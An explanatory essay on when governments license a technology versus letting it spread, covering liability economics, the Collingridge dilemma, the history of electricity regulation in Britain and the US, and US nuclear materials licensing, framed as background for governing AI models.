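# When to license a technology and when to let it spread: electricity, nuclear materials, biotechnology, cryptography and AI models

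## What it means to license a technology or let it spread

Licensing a technology means that anyone who wants to make, hold, sell or use it must first get permission, usually from a government agency, which can refuse, attach conditions or later revoke the permission. The alternative is open diffusion, in which people act without asking and society deals with harm through lawsuits, technical standards, insurance and criminal law. Every industrial country uses both approaches. A household can buy an electric motor without telling anyone, but a private company needs the state's consent to hold plutonium. Some biotechnology rules require permission and others leave people free to act without it. The United States restricted exports of cryptography for decades before dropping most of the restrictions.

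People are again debating whether to license a technology or let it spread, this time over AI models, and both sides argue from precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, cites a suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. It also cites a 2023 statement, published by Mozilla, in favor of openness and broad access.

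### From free use to a ban

Between doing nothing and forbidding everything the law has several intermediate positions. In order of strictness they run as follows.

| Regime | What a person must do before acting | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nothing; no licensing law covers the activity | Buying a hammer |
| Exemption | Nothing, within a limit that the licensing law sets | An American adult brews beer at home for the household; a commercial brewery needs a permit |
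| Registration | Tell the authority, which keeps a record and does not judge the merits | The owner of a hobby drone heavier than 250 grams enters it in the US aviation register |
| General license | Meet published conditions; everyone who meets them already has permission | Americans talk over citizens band radio without applying for a station license |
| Individual license | Apply, and wait for a decision on the particular case | A learner passes a test and receives a driving license |
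| State monopoly | Private parties cannot apply; a state body does the work itself | A state-owned chain makes nearly all of Sweden's shop sales of wine and spirits |
| Ban | Nobody may act | American manufacturers may not sell lead paint for homes |

The sharpest difference is between a general license, which lets an activity go ahead unless an agency withdraws its approval, and an individual license, which doesn't let it go ahead until the agency approves. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016) call both "permits", which they define as an agency's discretionary permission, open to review by a court, to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit.

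An exemption and a general license can feel identical to the person who uses them, because both can be used without paperwork. But an exemption is a safe harbor, meaning the agency cannot put an individual project that qualifies back under supervision. Under a general license, the agency can demand information, set performance conditions or withdraw the permission. These powers are worth little if users don't have to notify the agency, because it then doesn't know who is acting under the license.

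### What a license attaches to

A regulator also has to choose what to license. An American hospital that treats cancer with radioactive cobalt needs a license to possess the material, and that license specifies the permitted medical uses. The state licenses the hospital as a facility and the physician as a person. The manufacturer of the treatment machine needs clearance for it as a product, and a supplier that ships a cobalt source to a clinic abroad needs an export license. Information can also require a license. An engineer who invents a better machine in the United States must either get a license or wait six months after filing for a US patent before seeking one abroad, which gives officials time to look for military secrets.

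Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and judged that things without physical form are far harder to govern than physical things. In Vermeer's view, classifying secrets and protecting intellectual property are often necessary but seldom sufficient, and the regimes that work focus on physical assets that somebody can monitor.

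### When rules in advance beat lawsuits afterwards

The usual alternative to a license is liability. Its appeal is that it gives firms a reason to take precautions without requiring officials to understand how their factories work. A firm that must pay for the accidents it causes gains by spending more on precautions as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages.

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, set out four factors that decide whether this is enough:

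- **Who knows more about the risk.** Firms usually know their own hazards and the cost of reducing them, which favors liability. The advantage can pass to a public authority, for instance where it knows of a danger common to a whole industry that the individual firms underestimate.
- **Whether the injurer can pay.** A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so harm beyond its assets does not enter its calculations.
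- **Whether the injurer can escape suit.** Victims may be unable to trace a pollutant to its source, or each may suffer too little to go to court.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability costs nothing to run until somebody suffers harm, while a regulator must be at work all the time. Individual lawsuits are expensive, however. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal and related costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

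The second factor matters most for technologies that can do very great harm. In an invented example, a firm with $10 million in assets could cause a $1 billion accident, and spending $500,000 would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.9 percentage points is worth $9 million to society in expectation (0.009 × $1 billion), eighteen times the cost of the precaution. But the firm can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected saving is $90,000 (0.009 × $10 million) and it does not take the precaution. It would make the same choice even if its managers knew the odds exactly and every victim were certain to sue.

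A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this in general form. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. Society wants the *x* that minimizes

*x + p(x)h*,

while the firm minimizes

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

The two agree only if victims are certain to sue and the firm's assets cover the harm. In the invented case, the firm would buy the precaution once it had assets of about $56 million, or about $111 million if victims had only a 50% chance of suing. Courts can correct for a low chance of suit by raising damages in proportion, but this doesn't help when the firm's assets are too small, because it can't pay the larger sum either.

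The state has remedies short of a license. It can require a firm to hold minimum assets, or make a richer party with some control over the firm share its liability. It can also tax expected harm instead of waiting for actual harm. Under such a tax, the firm above would owe $10 million without the precaution and $1 million with it, so it would install the precaution at once. But somebody must estimate the 1% and 0.1% probabilities, which is hard for an accident that has never happened.

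The state can also order the precaution as a condition of operating. The weakness of this approach in Shavell's model is that the regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much any given firm could do, and so sets one standard, suited to the average. Suppose a second firm could cause at most a $10 million accident, with the same probabilities. The same $500,000 precaution would reduce expected harm by only $90,000, so the rule would waste $410,000. Meanwhile, firms more dangerous than the average do too little. Shavell therefore finds that it is often best to set a standard lower than the regulator would otherwise choose and add liability to push the riskier firms beyond it. Where assets or the chance of a suit are very low, liability adds nothing, and only the standard can make firms take precautions.

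An agency can enforce a safety standard without licensing firms, by using inspections and fines while they operate. An individual license adds a review of the particular firm before it starts, which in the model means the agency pays to learn *h*.

### What licensing costs

The agency needs time to gather that knowledge, and everyone waits in the meantime. Suppose the firm's plant would bring the public $20 million a year in net benefits. A six-month review then costs the public $10 million, more than the $8.5 million net gain from the precaution. Refusing the license would lose even more, and that loss is hard to see because people who would have gained from a product that never appeared seldom know it, whereas an official who licenses something harmful will hear from the victims.

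Licensing also protects existing license holders. Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the cost of applying is fixed, which burdens small applicants most, and that renewing is far easier than applying for the first time because the holder has already collected the data and learned the procedure. Established firms may therefore come to like the rules.

Licensing also gives officials discretion. The company behind the Keystone XL oil pipeline applied for a US border-crossing permit in 2008. The Obama administration refused it in 2015, the Trump administration granted it in 2017 and the Biden administration revoked it in 2021. The legal scholar Richard Epstein had attacked this kind of power in the 1990s, calling permitting a "racket" for administrative abuse. In the original, longer version of *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) concede that the power is vast and "ripe for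 administrative abuse", but call most of Epstein's attack an incomplete caricature, partly because he overlooked how much a general license can limit that power.

Rules set in advance can sometimes increase activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that because courts make mistakes, even a careful firm may lose a ruinous case, and fear of this keeps useful firms out of the market. If complying with a known safety standard reduces or removes liability, more of these firms will enter. This supports clear standards more than case-by-case permission, which leaves firms uncertain about the agency's decision instead of a court's.

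### General or individual

Biber and Ruhl choose between the two kinds of license by asking how much harm the activity can do and how much that harm varies from one instance to the next. They recommend a general license when both are low and an individual one when both are high. Mixed cases call for something intermediate, such as letting the applicant give notice and proceed unless the agency objects. Individual review lets the agency tailor conditions to each case, which is worthwhile only when the potential harm is serious and cases differ enough for tailoring to change the result.

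Reasons to lean toward a general license include heavy burdens on small firms, an agency that could not handle the applications, and political resistance that would block any stricter scheme. The two authors advise against relying on only one of these reasons, especially the political one.

Individual licensing can fail simply because there are too many things to license. *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency faced this problem with greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act required permits from sources that emitted more than a set tonnage, often 100 tons a year. That meant thousands of large plants for traditional pollutants, but the agency estimated at one point that it could mean six million sources for carbon dioxide. The agency tried to start with only the largest sources. Industry sued, partly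 betting that if the agency had to license every source, it would end up regulating none. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirement.

General licenses fail in the opposite way, by covering too much. The US Army Corps of Engineers lets people fill small areas of wetland under general permits. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests and General Permits* (2016) finds this sensible for a neighborhood power line with one pole in a wetland, but hard to defend for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) accept Biber and Ruhl's case for these permits in theory but argue that agencies such as the Corps often abuse them in practice. Two of the three are environmental advocates, so they aren't neutral. Still, under Biber and Ruhl's own rule, the pipeline would need individual review.

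### Deciding before the effects are known

All of this assumes that somebody can estimate the harm. With a new technology often nobody can, and the technology may be widespread by the time the estimates are good. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still change the technology, but it doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when no one could foresee the smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later these harms were obvious, but whole economies had grown up around the car.

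Licensing and open diffusion fall on opposite sides of this dilemma. Licensing gives the authority control over a technology early, when it must make decisions knowing almost nothing about it. Under open diffusion, knowledge comes quickly because many users discover the faults, but the authority loses some control with every copy sold.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. Croy objects that the ability to correct course is itself expensive, and that nobody can say early on how much of it is worth paying for. If the air pollution of later decades was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. The objection is sound against the advice as an unqualified rule, but it has less force if prediction is a matter of degree, as Croy also argues. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast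 than those of the first cars.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes a similar point from forty years of regulation. When a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, regulators know what to look for, even if they act late. Civil aviation and nuclear power lacked that advantage, but their risks lay in a limited number of facilities or standardized designs, run by competent organizations, so engineers could build in several layers of protection. The hardest cases, according to the article, include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined.

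General-purpose AI fits that description. An AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which are learned in training. Anyone who has both can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, then run and modify on their own machines. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Developers can use it to copy part of what a closed model can do without obtaining its weights.

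## Electricity

Companies that sent electricity through the streets needed public permission almost from the start, and governments often decided what they could charge and how long they could keep the business. Lamps, motors and appliances largely fit the popular view of electricity as a technology that spread without permission, because people could buy them and use them as they liked.

Governments licensed electricity suppliers less because electricity was dangerous than because suppliers had to dig up public roads and the first company to wire a street was likely to have it to itself. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at a lower total cost than two or more could. Suppose that each year the cables for a street of 100 households cost $5,000 and the power for each household costs $20. A single company can cover its costs by charging each household $70.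 If two companies each lay cables and split the customers evenly, they have to charge $120.

Larger companies could also make fuller use of their generators. A company couldn't store much electricity, so it had to own enough generators for its busiest hour, but one that served both offices and homes could use the same generators for each in turn. *How politics, economics, and institutions shaped electric utility regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2011) attributes the history of American regulation partly to politics and partly to the industry's lack of storage, its networks and its cost structure.

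### Britain's Act of 1882

Before 1882, a British company that wanted to lay electric cables in the streets needed its own Act of Parliament. Lord Sudeley, who presented the government's electricity bill in the House of Lords, put the cost of an Act at £10,000 or £20,000, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. According to *A Plea for Liberty*, a Victorian collection of essays against socialism, gas companies claimed a monopoly on using the streets for lighting as soon as the electric lamp looked like a rival. A parliamentary committee rejected that claim in 1879.

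The Electric Lighting Act 1882, printed in The Law Reports' *The Public General Statutes*, created two cheaper ways to get permission, both through the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. A license lasted up to seven years and required the local authority's consent. A provisional order could last longer and didn't need that consent, but it took effect only if Parliament confirmed it. Either could cap prices, require the company to serve a given area, and allow the Board to revoke the permission if the company failed to build. The Board could also change the safety rules at any time. A company with either kind of permission still needed the local authority's consent to run a line above a street, and a court could order it to remove a dangerous line even if the authority had agreed to it.

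The Act barred suppliers from prescribing a type of lamp or controlling how customers used the current. Customers only had to avoid disturbing the supply to others.

The Act also didn't restrict suppliers who had no need to dig up streets. From the mid-1880s, the Grosvenor Gallery in London sold electricity through wires strung across rooftops, without powers under the Act. Parliament didn't forbid unauthorized suppliers to compete with authorized ones until 1909, when it revised the earlier Acts (UK Parliament, 1909). The same law required companies to get the Board's consent before building a generating station on newly acquired land.

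The most disputed part of the 1882 Act was the buy-out clause. After 21 years, and every seven years after that, the local authority could force a company working under a provisional order to sell. The price was the market value of its land, buildings and equipment, with nothing for goodwill or future profits. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible, had dealt with gas monopolies as mayor of Birmingham and wanted to avoid creating another monopoly. The bill originally set the term at 15 years. Chamberlain accepted a maximum of 21 years because, according to Hansard, it had become clear within a few months that some installations would cost hundreds of thousands of pounds.

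Lord Salisbury, then in opposition, objected that a company would bear the whole loss if it failed, but that if it succeeded "the municipality would step in and sweep up all the benefits." The government replied that the companies were satisfied and that one was ready to make 95 applications.

### Did the Act hold Britain back?

By March 1888, the Board of Trade had granted 74 provisional orders and seven licenses, but it knew of no holder that had used one. In a debate that month, reported in Hansard, Lord Thurlow compared this with 120 electric light companies paying dividends in the United States and more than 600 local companies in the German and Austrian empires. Salisbury, by then prime minister, accepted that Parliament might have been too cautious, but recalled that its earlier bargains with gas and water companies had been very bad.

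In 1888 Parliament changed the term to 42 years and required buyers to value the equipment as a system ready to work. But it tightened one condition by normally requiring the local authority's consent for provisional orders. A looser rival bill, described in Hansard in April 1888, proposed that companies pay rent for the streets, at a suggested £20 a year for each mile of trench, and settle the construction timetable directly with the local authority.

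The number of orders rose from none in 1888 to 12 in 1889 and 74 in 1890. The longer term may not explain the whole rise, because the technology had also changed. One peer said that an electrician who would have hesitated in 1882 to supply a place a mile away would now undertake to supply houses 30 miles off.

The original clause cost investors a larger share of a company's value the later they expected its profits. If a hypothetical company earns the same profit every year forever, and an investor discounts future money at 8% a year, the first 21 years account for 80% of the present value of those profits and the first 42 years for 96%. Under the 1882 terms, the investor loses at most a fifth of the value, and less once the town has paid for the equipment. But if the company earns nothing for its first ten years, the 21-year term leaves 57% of the value and the 42-year term leaves 91%. Lord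 Emly raised roughly this concern in 1882, when he warned that towns would be able to buy just as the business became profitable.

The business historian Leslie Hannah thinks the clause mattered little, because 21 years would have been "an eternity to most investors," and that the early companies struggled because they had too few customers and unsuitable equipment. The economists William Kennedy and Robert Delargy blame the stock market. British electrical companies raised far more capital between 1880 and 1882 than those of any other country, and by the spring of 1882 their share prices were higher than any plausible profits could justify. When early sales disappointed, prices collapsed and investors turned away from the whole industry. Neither the Act nor competition from gas perceptibly affected how the shares performed that year.

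The price of gas may still have influenced customers. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry* examines the failure in terms of the relative prices of gas and electric light. In March 1888, the government's own spokesman did not know whether to blame the 21-year term or the difficulty of matching the price of gas.

In the Board of Trade's figures, local authorities held 15 of the 74 orders and two of the seven licenses. A town running its own system had no reason to fear a municipal buy-out, yet these permissions also went unused. This evidence is imperfect, because some towns owned gasworks and may have wanted to keep electricity out. Still, the buy-out clause seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle. It probably made raising money somewhat harder in a decade when that was already difficult.

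### American cities and states

The United States had no equivalent of the 1882 Act. Companies needed a franchise, which was permission from the city to use the streets on certain terms, often including a maximum price. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, most states had given cities broad control of their streets by 1880. Cities often granted several franchises and let competition determine prices and which companies survived. In Chicago, 45 electric companies had the legal right to operate in 1907.

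City politicians could use franchises to make money. In 1897, a group of Chicago aldermen set up their own company, Commonwealth Electric, and gave it a 50-year franchise, expecting the city's main supplier, Chicago Edison, to pay a high price to eliminate the competition. But Chicago Edison's head, Samuel Insull, had already secured exclusive rights to buy the equipment a rival would need, and he bought the company for $50,000.

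In 1898, as president of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, Insull told its members that competition was economically unsound in their business. He proposed instead that each company have an exclusive territory and, in return, that a public agency set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Many of his colleagues disliked inviting regulation, but the association accepted the proposal within a decade.

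Massachusetts already had a board that supervised gas and electric companies when Wisconsin and New York created commissions with much wider powers in 1907. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* dates the start of serious state regulation to about that year. By around 1920, almost every state had such regulation.

A commission typically protected a company from new rivals and required it to serve everyone in its territory at approved prices. The standard method set the revenue a company could collect at

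*R = O + rB*,

where *O* is its yearly operating cost, including depreciation and taxes, *B* is the value of the capital invested and *r* is the rate of return that the commission allows. A company with $80,000 in operating costs and $1 million in capital could collect $160,000 a year at an allowed return of 8%. The commission then approved prices that it expected to bring in that amount. This put a limit on monopoly profits, but the company knew its own costs much better than the commission did, and it had less reason to cut them if lower costs would soon mean lower prices.

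### Why the states took over

Insull's support for regulation has made economists suspicious of it. In the mainstream account, which Giberson describes in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, competition between electric companies was wasteful, and states stepped in to limit the prices of the monopolies that replaced it. Skeptics say the companies wanted states to protect them from competitors and from cities that were keeping prices low.

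Companies may also have needed protection for money they had already spent. A cable under a street has little value anywhere else. Once a company has laid it, the city can push prices down until they barely cover running costs, and the company will keep operating because closing would lose even more. Investors who expect this will refuse to lend or will charge more. On this account, a state commission made investment less risky by promising a fair return.

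Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used the bonds of individual electric companies from 1910 to 1919 to test whether state regulation made investment safer. If it did, companies in regulated states should have been able to borrow more cheaply. They could, but the difference was small. Hausman and Neufeld also found evidence of higher output in regulated states, which counts against the view that regulation simply helped monopolies restrict supply and raise prices.

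The small effect on bonds doesn't rule out a larger benefit to the companies. Bondholders get paid before shareholders, so a price cut imposed by a hostile city council would hit shareholders first, and bond yields might not reflect much of that risk. Regulation also may not have caused the higher output, because fast-growing states may have been quicker to regulate.

Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, looked instead at when states adopted regulation, using a hazard model. The model estimates how an unregulated state's chance of adopting regulation in a given year varies with the state's characteristics. Adoption was more likely in states with shortages of generating capacity, greater wealth and a smaller share of homes with electricity. States with a strong industrial or coal-mining presence also adopted regulation sooner.

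Capacity shortages fit the argument about protecting investment, since states with shortages had the most to gain from persuading companies to build. The link with unconnected homes suggests that legislators were responding to people who wanted electricity, while the industrial and mining pattern suggests that organized interests had influence. Knittel concludes that the results support both the contracting and interest-group explanations. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think the commissions were created only to benefit Insull's industry, although the industry did get the exclusive territories it had asked for.

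### The fight over voltage

None of this dealt directly with electric shock. On October 11, 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street as thousands watched. Three days later, New York's mayor offered a resolution in which he blamed light and power wires for many deaths in the previous month and called for burying them faster.

Thomas Edison, whose companies sold low-voltage direct current, instead called for legal limits on voltage in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, an article published that November. He cited a record of "nearly one hundred deaths". Most victims had been employees of lighting and telegraph companies, but falling wires had also killed pedestrians. Edison wanted to cap direct current at 600 or 700 volts and would have preferred to ban alternating current, whose direction reverses many times a second. He pointed to steam boilers as a model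 for enforcement, since New York already limited their pressure and inspected them regularly.

Edison argued that burying the wires would only move the danger. At one corner near Wall Street, underground conductors carrying just 110 volts had crossed, melting several feet of iron tube and the paving stones around it. At 2,000 volts, he warned, the current could pass into telephone lines and from there into people's homes.

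Edison was right that high voltage could kill, but he had a commercial interest in the rule he proposed. His rival George Westinghouse, who sold alternating-current systems, replied in the same magazine. The Westinghouse Legacy reproduces a December 1, 1889 *New York Times* review of the two articles. Westinghouse's side pointed out that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in New York in one year, while electricity had killed five.

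The main obstacle to a voltage limit was cost. The power that a line carries is its voltage times its current, and the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. For power *P*, voltage *V* and wire resistance *R*, the loss is

*P²R / V²*.

Raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the loss in the same wire to a hundredth, or allows a much thinner wire. Edison gave the example of a circuit of forty arc lamps, which needed 50 volts each and so ran at 2,000 volts. Splitting it into four circuits would reduce the voltage to 500 but take two and a half times as much copper, an expense he dismissed as merely a question of investment. With alternating current, a transformer could also reduce the voltage before the current entered a house, so companies could send it over long distances cheaply and still give customers a relatively safe supply.

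Edison argued for a voltage limit before Virginia's legislature in 1890, but it did not adopt one. Even the company he was connected with had already bought patents for an alternating-current system, over his protest, and in 1892 his business merged with a maker of alternating-current equipment to form General Electric. In New York, city crews began cutting down dangerous wires in December 1889. High voltage remained legal, and safety came to depend on where companies put the lines, how well they insulated them and who could get near them.

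### Insurers and inspectors

Fire was the main danger inside buildings, and it predated electric lighting. In London in 1887, existing forms of lighting caused 671 of 2,363 fires, according to fire brigade figures that Lord Thurlow gave Parliament. Electric lamps replaced open flames, but bad wiring could start a fire unseen inside a wall. Insurance companies, which had to pay for such fires, began writing rules for electrical installations in the early 1880s.

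In 1893, insurers brought the engineer William Henry Merrill to Chicago to examine the wiring at the World's Fair. The following year he opened a testing laboratory there with the insurers' support, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers sent it samples, and it listed products that met its standards. It later sent inspectors to factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples. No general federal law requires a household appliance to carry UL's mark, but many retailers and building inspectors expect that mark or one from a similar laboratory.

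The rules for wiring took longer to agree on. By 1895, five different codes were in use in the United States, so a fitting that satisfied one insurer might not satisfy another. Engineers, insurers and electrical companies met in 1896 to write a common code, which became the National Electrical Code of 1897.

The Code began as private advice, which insurers enforced by inspecting buildings. They could charge an owner with bad wiring a higher premium or refuse to issue a policy. Lenders usually required insurance before they would finance a building, so owners could not easily ignore the inspectors. Cities and states then wrote the Code into their building laws, which let public inspectors reject an installation whether or not the owner had insurance. Many places also began licensing electricians. Today, an American builder normally needs a permit and an inspection before the utility will connect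 a new house, but the residents don't need permission to plug in a lamp.

Insurance worked in place of a license for appliances because house fires were local, easy to see, and frequent enough for insurers to learn which fittings caused them. Insurers also had good reason to prevent fires because, unlike the poorly funded firms in Shavell's analysis, they could pay for the damage. Fire insurers had much less reason to prevent shocks that killed linemen but started no fires.

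Private testing can also fail when a manufacturer cheats. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with UL's mark to American homes between the 1950s and the 1980s. A breaker should cut the current before an overloaded wire gets hot enough to start a fire, but many of these did not do so reliably. A New Jersey court later found that the company had knowingly sold breakers it hadn't tested to UL's standards. Some are still in use, but each one mainly endangers the building it is in, and an electrician can replace it.

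## Nuclear materials

A few kilograms of plutonium can destroy a city, a far greater harm than the house fire a faulty circuit breaker can cause. The United States therefore regulated nuclear energy strictly from the start, making it a state monopoly. Eight years later, it let private companies in under license.

### From monopoly to license

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it the owner of all the country's "fissionable material". This meant plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction and makes up about 0.7% of the natural metal. The AEC also owned every plant that could produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could lend the material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon.

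The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 included a procedure for licensing industrial uses, which required a report to Congress and a 90-day wait. But a license couldn't cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even incidentally. A reactor running on uranium turns some of it into plutonium, so the restriction effectively ruled out private nuclear power.

In the opening section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress conceded that the social effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that it would have to revise the law. In the terms of Collingridge's dilemma, the country chose early control and learned more slowly as a result. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make progress only if it eased the limits on access to technical data.

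By February 1954, some of the uncertainty had gone. In a message to Congress that month, quoted in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* (Davis, 2013), President Eisenhower recalled that a nuclear submarine had seemed questionable in 1946, but the Navy had launched one three weeks earlier. Companies were studying power reactors largely at their own expense, and he expected them to spend more if the law let them invest in building some. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, he said the new law would eventually relieve taxpayers of the enormous cost of commercial development.

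Walker and Wellock give more weight to foreign rivalry. Forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear power, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and win influence over countries short of electricity. The monopoly also protected less than before, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949.

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, private companies could own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them, but they couldn't own the fuel. Eisenhower had also asked Congress to relax the rule on fuel. Congress refused, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of a letter from a budget official. The government kept title to all "special nuclear material", the Act's name for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and lent it to license holders. This arrangement ended in 1964, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Atomic Energy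 Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

Lawsuits could not have replaced these licenses. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that a worst-case reactor accident would cause $7 billion in property damage, while private insurers would cover only $60 million. This was a very large case of Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay. Companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection, so that year Congress capped their liability at $560 million per accident and had the government cover most of it. The cap brought firms into the industry, but it also weakened their financial reason to be careful and left more of the work of preventing accidents to the licensing staff.

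The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024) concludes that the two duties proved incompatible. In 1956, the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, near Detroit, despite the reservations of its panel of outside experts. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public. In 1974, Congress broke up the AEC and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Walker and Wellock, 2024).

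### Rules that depend on quantity

The 1954 Act required the AEC to base licensing criteria on a material's physical characteristics, quantity and intended use. The NRC now sorts special nuclear material into three categories. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*.

| Material | Category I (strictest) | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
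| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3% to 5%. A factory that makes their fuel can therefore hold tons of this uranium and remain in Category III. A thief would need an enrichment plant to turn it into a weapon.

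A site can't escape the top category by holding a little of each material. The NRC adds the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (*U*) to two and a half times the combined grams of uranium-233 (*V*) and plutonium (*P*), and places the site in Category I if

*U + 2.5(V + P) ≥ 5,000*.

A laboratory with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium is below the separate limit for each material. But plutonium is weighted 2.5 times as heavily as uranium-235, so the laboratory's combined total is 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, and it must meet the strictest rules.

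The category determines how heavily a site must guard its material and how it must track it. According to *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002), a notice in the Federal Register, Category I sites took a physical inventory every six months, Category II sites every two to six months and Category III sites once a year. Category I, the strictest, didn't have the most frequent inventories, probably because its sites also had to monitor their material closely between counts.

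Natural uranium and thorium, which the law calls source material, are much less dangerous, and most small users never apply for a license. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Small quantities of source material*, companies, universities, hospitals and government agencies have a general license to hold up to 7 kg at a time, including no more than 1.5 kg in forms that spread easily, such as powders, liquids or gases. They can normally receive up to 7 kg a year in those forms and 70 kg a year overall. A separate general license in the same code covers exports of up to 10 kg per shipment to most countries.

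These limits have more to do with poisoning than with bombs. Seven kilograms is less than a thousandth of the natural uranium that international inspectors associate with one weapon, but inhaling or swallowing a large amount of uranium can damage the kidneys. An older version of *Small quantities of source material* allowed 15 pounds, or about 6.8 kg, in any form. The NRC added the tighter limit for powders, liquids and gases in 2013, in the first major revision of these rules since 1961. The NRC explained in *Distribution of Source Material to Exempt Persons and to General Licensees* (2013), published in the Federal Register, that it needed to understand how people were using these materials and in what quantities.

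The NRC required suppliers, who are far fewer than users, to get individual licenses and report what they distributed. It did not make every user register, but it can write to a user and demand information within 30 days.

Smoke detectors show the same division between makers and users. Many contain a speck of americium-241, a radioactive element made in reactors. According to the NRC, a coated foil in these detectors supplies a steady stream of ions, or charged particles, which let a small current flow through the air. Smoke disrupts the current and sets off the alarm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certain items containing byproduct material*, anyone can own a detector with up to one microcurie of americium, about 0.3 millionths of a gram, without a license, but the manufacturer needs one. A broader exemption in *Gas and aerosol detectors containing byproduct material* has no fixed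 limit on the amount, but applies only if the manufacturer holds a specific license for the product.

The exemption for smoke detectors works because each one is nearly harmless and few people collect them. In the 1990s, a Michigan teenager collected them and combined their americium with other radioactive materials in his mother's garden shed. The Environmental Protection Agency had to dismantle the shed and bury it as radioactive waste.

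### Fake companies with real licenses

The radioactive sources in industrial gauges and medical machines are less dangerous than bomb materials but more dangerous than smoke detectors. They can't produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could use conventional explosives to scatter them in a "dirty bomb". Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, have repeatedly tested whether licensing keeps such sources from people who shouldn't have them.

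In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a fake company and obtained a genuine license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within a month. They then altered copies of the license and got suppliers to agree to sell them far more radioactive material than the NRC had approved. They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew the application when it wanted to visit the company first. The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants and added site visits, but in 2016 one of GAO's three fake companies still obtained a license. In 2022, GAO investigators used forged licenses to get two suppliers to ship radioactive sources, and refused the shipments on delivery.

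The early tests exposed poor checks on applicants, which site visits can improve. The forgeries exposed a different gap, because a paper license protects the public only if the seller confirms with the regulator that it is real, and sellers didn't have to do this for the quantities GAO ordered.

### Counting plutonium

A national regulator can't be expected to catch its own government making a bomb, so that job falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

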